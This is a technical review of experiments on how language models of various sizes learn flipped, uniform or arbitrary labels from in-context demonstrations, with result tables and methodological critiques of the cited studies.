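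Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested eight base models, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, on 14 text-classification datasets. In the contradicting prompts, they gave every class the label of another class and kept this mapping consistent within each prompt. On two-class tasks, they counted an answer as correct only when the model gave the right label a higher probability than that label's median across the dataset, so a model could not gain by favouring "negative" for every input.

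With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) averaged 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones. GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) fell from 54.2% to 42.0%. Permuted labels lowered GPT-J's score by 28 points, while random labels lowered it by 15. Both kinds of prompt contain many wrong labels, so the extra drop presumably came from the consistent pattern in the permuted ones.

The other check used the nine datasets with more than two classes. In these, a model that follows the mapping gives the same wrong label to every input of a class, instead of spreading its mistakes over all the wrong labels. Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the demonstrations assigned to the input's class. Relative to random choice, this rate doubled between zero and 40 demonstrations, so a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 was learning the contradicting mapping, at least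 in part.

Krishna Kumar's results on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four categories, look more like confusion. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time, down from 85.6% with natural labels, and the demonstrated wrong label 20.8% of the time. The other two labels averaged about 18% each, so the model gave the demonstrated label only slightly more often. Eight demonstrations give about two per class, which may be enough to disrupt the model's usual answers but too few for it to learn which label replaced which.

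Even smaller models also move towards flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* covers seven models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 16 datasets that require a model to understand a passage. All seven scored higher on the flipped labels with demonstrations than without, and the attention-based models gained most as the number of demonstrations grew. These gains show that the labels influenced the models, but overriding a prior on a two-class test would require a score above 50%. A model whose prior is right 80% of the time starts at about 20% on the flipped version of such a test, so it could gain 25 points and still be below chance.

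### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Labels affect small models most strongly when every demonstration in the prompt has the same label. Liu tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks with two possible answers. In the main task, the input was a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and the answer was "dog" or "cat". Each prompt had eight demonstrations, which either had balanced labels or all had the label that was wrong for the test input.

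| Model | Balanced labels | One wrong label throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B scored 90% to 100% on the task with no demonstrations. The collapse also appeared on three other tasks (sentiment, hot or cold, big or small) in the three models that Liu tried, and in a four-way version with bird and fish added. Doubling the demonstrations to 16 did not help Pythia-1B. The gap is wider in the larger models because they do better with balanced labels, while nearly all the models are already at zero in the last column. Liu instead interprets the wider gap as a stronger effect.

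A single demonstration with a different label can undo the effect. Qwen3-8B scored 0% when all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat" and 42% when seven were. The position of the differently labeled demonstration mattered even more. Placing it just before the test input raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it first left accuracy at 0%.

Liu used activation patching to find where in the model this happens. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt with balanced labels and saves the outputs of its attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt with one wrong label throughout, replacing the outputs of a few layers with the saved ones. If the model now gives the right answer, the change in labels was affecting the answer through those layers.

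In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of three of the 16 attention layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. With balanced labels the probability was 0.443, so three layers recovered about 98% of the gap. Liu then tried all 560 possible sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18%, and the chosen one ranked second. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was more spread out, and recovering 89% of the gap took five layers.

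Patching shows where the labels enter the calculation, but it does not show that the model had the right answer all along, because the saved outputs come from a prompt with better labels and carry that information with them. Liu supports the claim that the model had the right answer with a second method, the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into an answer, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, this answer was right nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even when every demonstration had the wrong label, but 0% of the time by layer 14.

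There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, accuracy also fell in the later layers when the labels were balanced, from about 100% to 49%, so uniform labels made an existing drop larger. Second, Liu counted only test inputs whose right answer was "dog", so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also score 100%. Liu repeated the experiment with the roles of dog and cat exchanged, but checked only the models' final answers.

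Halawi and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with a more demanding score and more varied tasks. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels up to about layer 13 of 28, and then the two diverged. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct labels. The gain was under 3 points in GPT2-XL and under 1 point in GPT-NeoX, the other two models for which they list scores. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to permuted labels. So the middle layers do seem to favour the true label before the demonstrations take full effect, but their near-perfect accuracy in Liu's experiment is probably due to its very easy task.

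In a further test, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, and the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The middle layers' early advantage therefore depends on meaningful label words, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's prior.

### Copying a label or following a mapping

Liu's result is striking, but the models may not have been doing anything wrong. Liu accepts that if eight inputs in a row have the answer "cat", one sensible guess is that the answer is always "cat". On a Bayesian account, the model uses the demonstrations to work out which task it faces, and a constant label is strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. A model that has inferred this rule would give the same answers as one that repeats the last few labels, so we can't tell the two apart using uniform labels.

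To argue against the Bayesian reading, Liu labeled each demonstration with one of five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). No sensible task matches such labels, so Liu reasoned that under this reading the model should return to ordinary answers. Across four models, the five nonsense words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the only allowed answers.

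The experiment shows that small models take the list of possible answers from the prompt. It is less clear that this counts against inference, since eight demonstrations that never use the word "dog" are decent evidence that the next answer won't be "dog" either. Liu also argues that no Bayesian reasoner would compute the right answer and then throw it away. But a calculation can represent what an input means at one stage and combine it with the labels at a later one, and we can't judge from the order of the stages whether the result is reasonable.

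A better way to tell copying from following is to balance the labels and change only which input each label goes with. A model that follows the mapping will react to this change, while one that copies the most frequent or most recent label won't. Gao and Gao tested this in base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with labels such as "foo" and "bar". They replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one from the other class and kept the label the same. This moved the log-odds of the answer by up to 2.87 in one model, but by only 0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class moved them by 0.08. The answer therefore depended on the class of the sentence beside each label, which wouldn't be expected if the models only copied labels.

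The attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J work in a similar way. The researchers used a toy dataset to pick the five heads that focused most on the labels of earlier demonstrations from the same class as the test input. Switching off these five, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads did almost nothing. The heads copy labels, but which labels they copy depends on the class of the input, and that amounts to following the mapping.

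Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, ran the balanced comparison on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and swapped the labels of the two SST-2 classes. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave answers consistent with the demonstrations 79% to 85% of the time. This fell to between 42% and 54% when the researchers broke the pairing between inputs and labels while keeping the same inputs and labels in the prompt. Because the labels were the same, repeating one could not produce that difference. The models were about as accurate with one assignment of labels as with the other, and near chance with no demonstrations, so they seem to have had no strong preference to overcome. Models of this size can therefore learn which label goes with which class, but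 they have difficulty doing so against a strong prior.

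## Learning labels that have no meaning for the task

Unlike flipped labels, unrelated labels don't conflict with a model's prior. No model tends to write "foo" after a bad review without examples, so a score reliably above chance must come from the demonstrations.

The model still has to find the mapping, which takes two steps. First, it has to work out which difference between the inputs the labels mark, because "foo" and "bar" could separate bad reviews from good ones, but also short reviews from long ones, or reviews of comedies from reviews of thrillers. Then it has to match each label to the right side of that difference. Natural labels such as "positive" and "negative" make the first step much easier because they name the difference. With "foo" and "bar", the model has to infer it from the labeled reviews alone.

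A model also relies on its training to work out the difference, since it can't notice that one group of reviews contains praise unless it knows what praise looks like. Wei, Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the input words in each prompt with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally did no better than guessing once 25% to 50% of the words had been replaced, and large models once 75% to 100% had been. With every word replaced, even PaLM-540B and code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model, did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. Tests with unrelated labels therefore measure whether a model can attach an arbitrary word to a kind of input it already understands, not whether it can learn an entirely new concept.

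### "Foo" and "bar" in place of "positive" and "negative"

Wei, Wei and colleagues kept the set-up of their flipped-label test and added TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types, which they labelled "Foo", "Bar", "Iff", "Roc", "Ket" and "Dal". They compared each model's accuracy with unrelated labels to its accuracy with natural ones.

Larger models scored higher with both natural and arbitrary labels. When arbitrary labels replaced natural ones, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and the largest InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM models lost very little. The paper takes this as evidence that the ability to learn arbitrary labels emerges with scale.

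A large loss doesn't mean that a model cannot learn the labels, however. With "foo" and "bar" on the film reviews of SST-2, text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model, scored 80%, and text-babbage-001 scored 91%. Instruction tuning may have helped them, but these are still scores from the small end of the range. The size of the loss depends on how much the natural words had been helping, so a model can lose a lot and remain far above chance. To find out whether small models can learn arbitrary labels at all, it is better to ask whether they beat chance, and the answer varies by dataset:

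| Dataset | Task | Which models beat chance with unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TREC, SUBJ, FP | sentiment, question type, subjectivity, financial sentiment | even small models, without many demonstrations |
| ETHOS | hate speech or not | PaLM from 62 billion parameters; in Codex, only code-davinci-002 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | PaLM only at 540 billion; in Codex, only code-davinci-002 |

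The ETHOS and RTE results come from prompts with eight demonstrations per class. Both smaller Codex models and PaLM-8B scored around chance on the two datasets, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. Each of PaLM's three sizes is about eight or nine times the one before, so the experiment shows only that the size threshold for RTE is between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

The RTE result may have little to do with labels. Kossen and colleagues found that small models struggle to beat guessing on this kind of task even when the labels are natural and correct. A model that can't tell whether one sentence follows from another can't learn which pairs to label "foo" and which "bar". So the improvement with size on RTE probably reflects a growing ability to judge the sentences as well as any growing ability to learn labels. Film reviews are a better test of label learning because even small models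 can tell good reviews from bad ones, and small models succeed on that task.

What the smallest models learn seems to be fragile. Wei, Wei and colleagues gave InstructGPT models "foo" and "bar" demonstrations from SST-2 and tested them on Rotten Tomatoes, another collection of film reviews, and then did the reverse:

| Demonstrations → test | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
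|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

When only the source of the reviews changed, the two larger models applied the mapping almost as well as before, but the smallest fell to chance. If it had learned that "foo" goes with bad reviews, it should have done better than chance. Perhaps it was matching each test review to demonstrations of similar style or length, which would work only while both came from the same collection.

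The wording of the prompt also affected small models more. On SST-2, TREC and RTE, Wei, Wei and colleagues replaced "Input" and "Output" with words that fit the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets, even though "Sentiment" should have made the mapping easier to find by naming the relevant difference. The largest model hardly changed. Wei, Wei and colleagues suggested that words related to the task encourage small models to fall back on their priors. It is less likely that the small model wrote "positive" where it should have written "foo", because in Liu's experiments, models of similar or smaller scale gave almost no probability to the natural answer once the demonstrations used nonsense words. Small models seem to adopt new label words easily but have more trouble learning which word goes with which input.

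On these tasks, models in the same InstructGPT family learned arbitrary labels at a smaller size than they learned to override their priors, so unrelated and flipped labels need separate tests. The largest gap between the two was 74 points, for text-curie-001 on SST-2. Middle-sized models had the widest gaps because the smallest often did little better than guessing with either kind of label and the largest could handle both.

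### Numbers, letters, fruit and random tokens

The result might be specific to "foo" and "bar", so Wei, Wei and colleagues also tried numbers, letters and fruit names, and swapped which label stood for which class within each set. They used 250 test inputs per dataset where enough existed. The choice of labels usually made little difference, and natural labels had no consistent advantage over unrelated ones. They left two further datasets, QNLI and WSC, out of the main experiments because both were too hard with any labels, including natural ones.

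All these tests used code-davinci-002, so they show that the choice of labels made little difference for one large model, but it might matter for a smaller one. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-3 davinci and OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter open model from Meta, both did better with numbers and letters than with symbols such as "@" and "#". They suggested that numbers and letters are more natural labels because they are more common in training text.

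The choice of labels matters more when they are truly random. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) drew 500 random assignments of labels to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's vocabulary, and tested them on LLaMA-2 70B. To separate the difficulty of the tokens from the difficulty of the task, they replaced the reviews with the natural labels, so a demonstration might pair "positive" with an arbitrary token. The test pair had already appeared in the prompt, so the model only had to look it up.

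It did so with an average macro-F1 of 92.7% on the two-class labels, but the standard deviation across assignments was 15 points. On DBpedia, which has many more classes, the average was 59.8% and the standard deviation nearly 20 points. Assignments that were easy to look up also tended to be easier in the real classification tasks, though the correlation was modest (0.34 to 0.42). Some arbitrary labels are therefore much harder than others, even for a model of 70 billion parameters. The size comparison by Wei, Wei and colleagues used a single set of nonsense words for all the models, so part of a model's loss could come from how well those words suited it.

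### Separating recognition from learning

Pan and colleagues set out to measure task recognition and task learning separately, in 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic or stance, and relations between sentences. They used base models from three families: GPT-3 at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion, and OPT at six sizes from 350 million to 66 billion. Each model faced three conditions:

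- **Gold:** natural labels, all correct, in a prompt that names the task, such as "The sentiment is positive". Recognition and learning can both help.
- **Random:** the same prompts, with labels drawn by chance. The demonstrations contain no mapping, so only recognition can help.
- **Abstract:** numbers, letters or symbols as labels, in a bare prompt that says nothing about the task. The model has to learn the mapping.

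The abstract labels changed classes at random from prompt to prompt, so any bias a symbol has towards one class averages out. Pan and colleagues repeated every condition with three prompt wordings and averaged the results.

Accuracy in the random condition stayed roughly flat as models grew. Even GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations, and OPT-350M beat it by about 5. In the abstract condition, small models mostly scored below their random-condition results, but accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt had more demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-condition results. OPT-66B and davinci needed only 16 demonstrations to match their gold scores. LLaMA-65B improved in the same way but did not match its gold scores. Pan and colleagues concluded that models of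 any size can recognise tasks, but that task learning requires larger models.

The two conditions do not cleanly separate recognizing a task from learning it. A bigger model probably knows the task better, which should raise its score in the random condition, but Kossen and colleagues found that it also reacts more strongly to random labels, which should lower the score. These effects may cancel out, keeping the score flat and hiding an improvement in recognition as models grow. Pan and colleagues also accept that a model might succeed in the abstract condition by recognizing a familiar concept and then attaching the new symbol to it.

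Task difficulty had the same effect here as in the experiments by Wei, Wei and colleagues. Among GPT-3 models given 32 demonstrations, accuracy with abstract labels rose clearly with model size on sentiment tasks but much less on natural language inference, the family of tasks that includes RTE. Pan and colleagues took this to mean that on harder tasks, models depend more on the natural wording of the prompt and on their priors. An average over 16 datasets of mixed difficulty is therefore a poor guide to what a small model can do on the easy ones. The smallest InstructGPT model scored 80% on SST-2, which doesn't fit the statement that small models "are unable to perform" task learning, even allowing for that model's instruction tuning.

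Matching the gold score is also easier than it sounds. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on the same 16 datasets. With 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, these models averaged between 44.6% and 55.7%. Guessing would give roughly 40%, since half of the datasets have two classes and the rest have three to six. Wang and colleagues used bare prompts for the gold condition, and davinci is far bigger than any of their models, so its gold score may well have been higher. But if a model does only a little better than guessing with correct labels, its score has little room to fall when numbers replace them.

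### Two verdicts on davinci

The two papers differ on GPT-3 davinci. Pan and colleagues present it as one of their clearest cases of a large model learning new labels. Wei, Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks davinci lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model when "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels. They called it the only large model that seemed unable to learn such mappings, and said they did not know why.

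| | Wei, Wei and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 7 | 16 |
| Demonstrations | 16 per class | 8, 16 or 32 in total |
| Unrelated labels | "foo" and "bar", in a fixed assignment | numbers, with a new assignment for each prompt |
| Prompt with unrelated labels | "Input: … Output: …" | three similarly bare layouts |
| Prompt with natural labels | the same bare format | a worded prompt that names the task |
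| Test inputs per dataset for davinci | 100 | 150 |
| Finding for davinci | often the largest loss in its family | matches its natural-label score with 16 demonstrations |

The number of demonstrations can't explain the difference, because davinci did worse in the experiment that gave it at least as many as the other. The wording of the natural-label prompts doesn't explain it either, because Pan and colleagues compared davinci's performance with its performance when the prompt described the task, which should be harder to match.

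Part of the conflict comes from what each paper measured. Wei, Wei and colleagues measured how far scores fell when the labels changed, and a model can have both the largest drop in its family and the highest score. For example, if curie, the next model down, fell from 60% to 55% and davinci fell from 85% to 70%, davinci's drop would be three times as large, but it would still score 15 points higher with the new labels. Small GPT-3 models that were close to guessing with natural labels had little to lose, which makes davinci's drop look worse. This would reconcile a large drop with a rising curve, but not with the finding that davinci had no drop.

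The mix of tasks may explain more of the difference. Many of the 16 datasets are hard, such as detecting a writer's stance or judging whether one sentence implies another. If davinci scored barely above chance on these with gold labels, it could match that score without learning much. The other paper's seven datasets include easier ones, such as SST-2 and SUBJ, where there was more accuracy to lose. But both sets include easy and hard tasks, so testing this explanation directly would require davinci's scores on the datasets the papers share.

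The labels themselves are the other likely cause. Davinci did worse with symbols than with numbers, so the choice of labels affected it, and Wei, Wei and colleagues tried alternatives to "foo" and "bar" only on code-davinci-002. They also kept the same assignment of labels throughout. If davinci slightly associated "foo" with praise, or slightly preferred one word over the other, that bias would have pushed its answers in the same direction on every prompt. Pan and colleagues assigned labels at random, which would have cancelled the first of these biases.

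No one has tested these explanations separately, so davinci's results are weak evidence for either side. They cannot support the suggestion by Wei, Wei and colleagues that only models larger than davinci can learn arbitrary mappings. Their own results also count against that suggestion, since PaLM-62B learned the unrelated labels on ETHOS with about a third of davinci's parameters.

### Newer and smaller models

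Results from open models released since GPT-3 are clearer on easy tasks. Li, Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on SST-2, AG News and a set of customer reviews, replacing the labels with arbitrary tokens. With 32 demonstrations, scores generally rose with size, but the 7-billion-parameter model was well above chance and not far behind the 70-billion-parameter model. They averaged 20 runs with 256 test inputs each, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

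Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, removed the meaning from the inputs as well as the labels. Each input was a string of random tokens containing one "feature" token that determined the label. If "ids" goes with "gluten", then the correct answer to "40 ids node" is "gluten". The other tokens are distractors. Nothing in the training text could have taught a model these pairs, and an answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the right label above every other token in its vocabulary. With two features and two labels, the results were:

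| Model | No distractors | 2 distractors | 5 distractors | 10 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 25.5% | 13.7% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 55.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% | 37.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 97.5% | 87.6% | 75.1% | 65.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 96.4% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 99.4% | 95.0% | 82.3% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.7% | 71.8% |

Without distractors, the task is only a lookup, and a model with 410 million parameters does it almost perfectly. Size matters a great deal below 410 million parameters and much less above. With ten distractors, Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B do about equally well, although Pythia-12B is nearly 30 times the size. Distractors make the task harder because the model has to work out which part of the input the label depends on.

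This fits the results on real text. Even a small model can learn to attach an arbitrary word to a category, at least when the category is a single token. Recognising the category takes a larger model when it depends on the meaning of a whole sentence or the relation between two sentences. But this task uses random tokens rather than text such as reviews, so it cannot measure how much size helps with categories that a model has to understand.

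### Classifying points instead of sentences

Wei, Wei and colleagues also ran a test in which the inputs were lists of numbers and the hidden rule was arithmetical. For each test input, a program generated a new problem with $N$ dimensions:

1. It drew a list of $N$ random coefficients, $a$, and a random point, $p$. Each coordinate of a point was a whole number between 1 and 1,000.
2. It multiplied each coordinate of $p$ by its coefficient and added up the results. The total became the threshold, $t$.
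3. It drew 16 points whose totals were above $t$ and 16 whose totals were not, and gave each group its own label.
4. It drew one more random point for the model to label.

The rule for a point $x$ is therefore

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_Nx_N > t$$

In a two-dimensional example with coefficients 2 and 1, the point (300, 400) sets the threshold at 2 × 300 + 400 = 1,000. The point (450, 200) has a total of 1,100 and gets one label, while (100, 700) has a total of 900 and gets the other. The prompt contains only the points and their labels, not the coefficients or the threshold, so the model has to infer the boundary between the two groups. With 16 dimensions, it has to infer a boundary that depends on 16 coefficients from 32 demonstrations.

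This is the paper's purest test of learning a mapping, because neither the labels nor the inputs have a meaning that could help. In 16 dimensions, the largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, beat guessing by 19 points, and no smaller one scored more than 9 points above guessing. With 100 test inputs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the smaller models may have been guessing, and the 10-point gap between the largest model and the best smaller one could be due to chance. Results at other dimensions make the gap more convincing, because the largest model stayed above guessing up to 64 dimensions, while the smaller ones fell to guessing level at around 16.

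PaLM showed no such trend. All three sizes could classify points in up to eight dimensions, with little difference between them. Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that size alone does not necessarily produce the ability to classify points in high dimensions, and that something else about the Codex models must have mattered. The gain within Codex can't be attributed to parameter count because the sizes of those models are unpublished.

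The PaLM result does not directly contradict the Codex one, however. Prompts with more than eight dimensions were too long for PaLM, so the PaLM models never took the 16-dimensional test on which the Codex models differed. They might have differed there too. Up to eight dimensions, an 8-billion-parameter base model learned an unfamiliar numerical rule about as well as one nearly 70 times its size, and neither family did better than a support vector machine, a standard statistical method for finding the boundary between two groups.

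## How the number of examples changes the gap

Most comparisons between large and small models used prompts of one length. Wei, Wei and colleagues ran the flipped-label test only with 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in total, so their result shows which models follow flipped labels after 32 demonstrations, but not whether the other models would follow them after 100.

We can think of each demonstration as a piece of evidence. With no demonstrations, the model favors the natural label. Each flipped demonstration is evidence against that label, and the model changes its answer once this evidence outweighs its initial preference. If this is roughly right, asking how many demonstrations a model needs to override its prior is more informative than asking whether it can. Unrelated labels are a simpler case because the model has no initial preference to override.

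### Longer prompts with unrelated labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels and varied the number of demonstrations up to 32 per class. With more demonstrations, accuracy rose more for large models than for small ones in all three families (GPT-3, Codex and PaLM). To save money, they left out InstructGPT and GPT-3 davinci, so the "large" GPT-3 model in this comparison has only about 6.7 billion parameters. Some curves stop short of 32 per class because the prompts grew too long for the models.

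Part of the difference probably comes from tasks such as RTE, on which small models struggle with any labels.

The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models scored close to 0% on most datasets when given one demonstration per class. Guessing between "foo" and "bar" would give about 50%, so the models were presumably answering with other words, as Wei, Wei and colleagues suggest. The problem disappeared with two or more demonstrations per class. The second demonstration of each class seems to have taught the models which words counted as answers, which is different from learning which word goes with which input.

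Pan and colleagues used prompts with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations in total, so their longest prompt matches the middle of the range in the other paper. They report that small models performed about the same with abstract labels at all three lengths, while large models kept improving. With random labels, accuracy stayed flat for models of every size.

Their appendix lists scores for single datasets, but the tables repeat the same columns of numbers under different datasets' names. Only the first four datasets seem to have escaped the error. They are hate speech in tweets, two tests of a tweet's stance (on atheism and feminism), and SICK, which asks how two sentences relate. Averaging the abstract-label scores over these four gives:

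| GPT-3 model | Parameters | 8 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | 37% | 44% | 43% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 38% | 42% | 43% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 42% | 49% | 54% |

Guessing would score about 38%. All the small models improved when the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 16, and ada gained as much as davinci. After that, davinci gained another 5 points, while the others gained about 1 point or none. With 150 test inputs per dataset, the standard error of each average is about 2 points, so the table suggests this pattern but doesn't prove it. Over the same four datasets, scores with random labels fell by 1 to 7 points between 8 and 32 demonstrations, which agrees with the finding that random labels do more damage in longer prompts.

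Results with flipped labels also suggest that small models get something from a longer prompt. Krishna Kumar found that small models' accuracy on the true labels fell as the number of flipped demonstrations grew from one to eight. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all seven small models had learning curves of the same general shape on flipped labels.

### Flipped labels up to the limit of the prompt

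Kossen and colleagues measured performance at every number of demonstrations, from zero to as many as a model could take. A language model predicts each word of its input from the words before it, so they filled a prompt with demonstrations and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible labels at each label's position. The prediction at the 21st label tests the model with 20 demonstrations, so one run yields a score for every number of demonstrations.

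For the flipped-label test, they rotated the labels on tasks with more than two classes, scored predictions against the flipped labels, and averaged the results over 100 random sets of demonstrations. They also recorded entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the labels. It is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when it is split evenly between two labels, and 1.39 when it is split evenly among four.

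The table compares LLaMA-2's results with flipped and natural labels, using the longest prompt possible for each task. "Accuracy lost" is in percentage points, and "entropy added" measures how much less certain the model was with flipped labels.

| Task | Classes | Demonstrations | Accuracy lost, 7B | 13B | 70B | Entropy added, 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 140 | 34 | 14 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
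| Subjective or objective | 2 | 79 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 76 | 26 | 18 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 73 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 45 | 47 | 37 | 51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

On the three two-class tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model followed flipped labels almost exactly as accurately as natural ones. Its predictions remained less certain with flipped labels, and Kossen and colleagues report that this uncertainty levelled off instead of shrinking towards zero as the prompt grew. On SST-2 the remaining difference was small, an added entropy of 0.17, which is the difference between complete certainty and a 96–4 split. The 7-billion-parameter model's added entropy was 0.52, which corresponds to a 79–21 split.

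Kossen and colleagues concluded that label relationships learned in training have an effect that demonstrations can't remove, and wrote that their results do not support the 2023 claim that large models can override their priors. But they used a stricter standard than Wei, Wei and colleagues did, requiring flipped labels to eventually match natural ones in both accuracy and confidence. If override means a follow rate above chance, then LLaMA-2 70B clearly overrode its prior on film reviews.

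Model size did not help on AG News. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 51 points, so it followed the rotated labels at most about half the time. If its accuracy with natural labels was as high as one would expect, it still did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. AG News gave each class only about 11 demonstrations, compared with 70 on SST-2, and its mapping has four parts to learn instead of two. Either difference could explain the poor result, and the experiment can't separate them because the length of the news stories limits the number of demonstrations.

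A small entropy gap is a sign that a model has learned the flipped mapping only when its accuracy is also high. A model can be just as certain when it is still answering from its prior. Falcon 7B did this on financial sentiment, where flipping the labels raised its entropy by only 0.02 but lowered its accuracy by 34 points.

### What the smallest models did

The curves that Kossen and colleagues chose for their main text come from models of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and these clearly rise above chance on flipped labels. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the appendix lists how many points accuracy fell when the labels were flipped. Since no model can score above 100% with natural labels, subtracting the loss from 100 gives the highest possible follow rate:

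| Model | Demonstrations on SST-2 | Accuracy lost | Highest possible follow rate | Follow rate if natural accuracy was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 66 | 22 | 78% | 68% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 140 | 34 | 66% | 56% |
| Falcon 7B | 67 | 49 | 51% | 41% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 67 | 63 | 37% | 27% |

The standard errors of the losses are 5 to 6 points. The LLaMA models probably overrode their priors to some extent, while the Falcon models did not, even with 67 demonstrations, about twice as many as in the 2023 test. The four models have the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the differences of up to 41 points between them. Prompt length does not explain them either, since LLaMA-2 7B was given twice as many demonstrations as the original LLaMA 7B and seems to have followed them less.

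Kossen and colleagues put ten demonstrations from SST-2 in the prompt and made some of them exact copies of the test review, with its natural, arbitrary or flipped label attached. One copy raised accuracy but did not make it perfect, so the models did not simply look up the matching review. With four copies, accuracy was perfect for all three kinds of label, with almost no variation between the models. Even the smaller models can therefore give an answer that contradicts their prior. They have more trouble with ordinary demonstrations, where no review matches the test review and they have to work out what the labels have in common.

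### Checking that the prior causes the gap

If the gap between natural and flipped labels comes from the model's prior, it should disappear when the model has no prior. Kossen and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they replaced the natural labels with "A" and "B", assigned either way round. Models learned both assignments about equally easily, which suggests that they had no preference between them. They learned more slowly than with natural labels and faster than with flipped ones, as expected if the prior helps learning with natural labels, is absent with "A" and "B", and hinders learning with flipped labels.

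The other check used the private messages from the authorship task. Swapping the two authors' names made almost no difference to accuracy, and the differences in entropy were much smaller than on the standard tasks. The larger LLaMA-2 models slightly preferred the correct names. Kossen and colleagues think this is because some messages greet the other person by name, which gives a clue about who wrote them.

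The researchers also tried adding an instruction before the demonstrations, such as "ignore all prior knowledge", a request to flip the meaning of every answer, or a sentence explaining that negative means positive and positive means negative. On film reviews, these instructions helped LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B when the prompt had few demonstrations. They did not help in long prompts, where performance still levelled off below the score with natural labels. They had a surprisingly weak effect on LLaMA-2 70B.

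### Later demonstrations count for more

If a model simply added up the evidence from each demonstration, their order would not matter. To test this, Kossen and colleagues used prompts that switched from natural to flipped labels, prompts that switched from flipped to natural, and prompts that alternated between the two after every demonstration. After equal numbers of natural and flipped demonstrations, a model that weighed them all equally would have given the same answers in all three cases.

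The answers differed significantly on almost every combination of model and task. Models leaned towards whichever label mapping they had just seen, flipped or natural. LLaMA-2 70B at first seemed to be an exception on hate speech, but a clear difference appeared there too when the researchers moved the switch later in the prompt, after 30 demonstrations.

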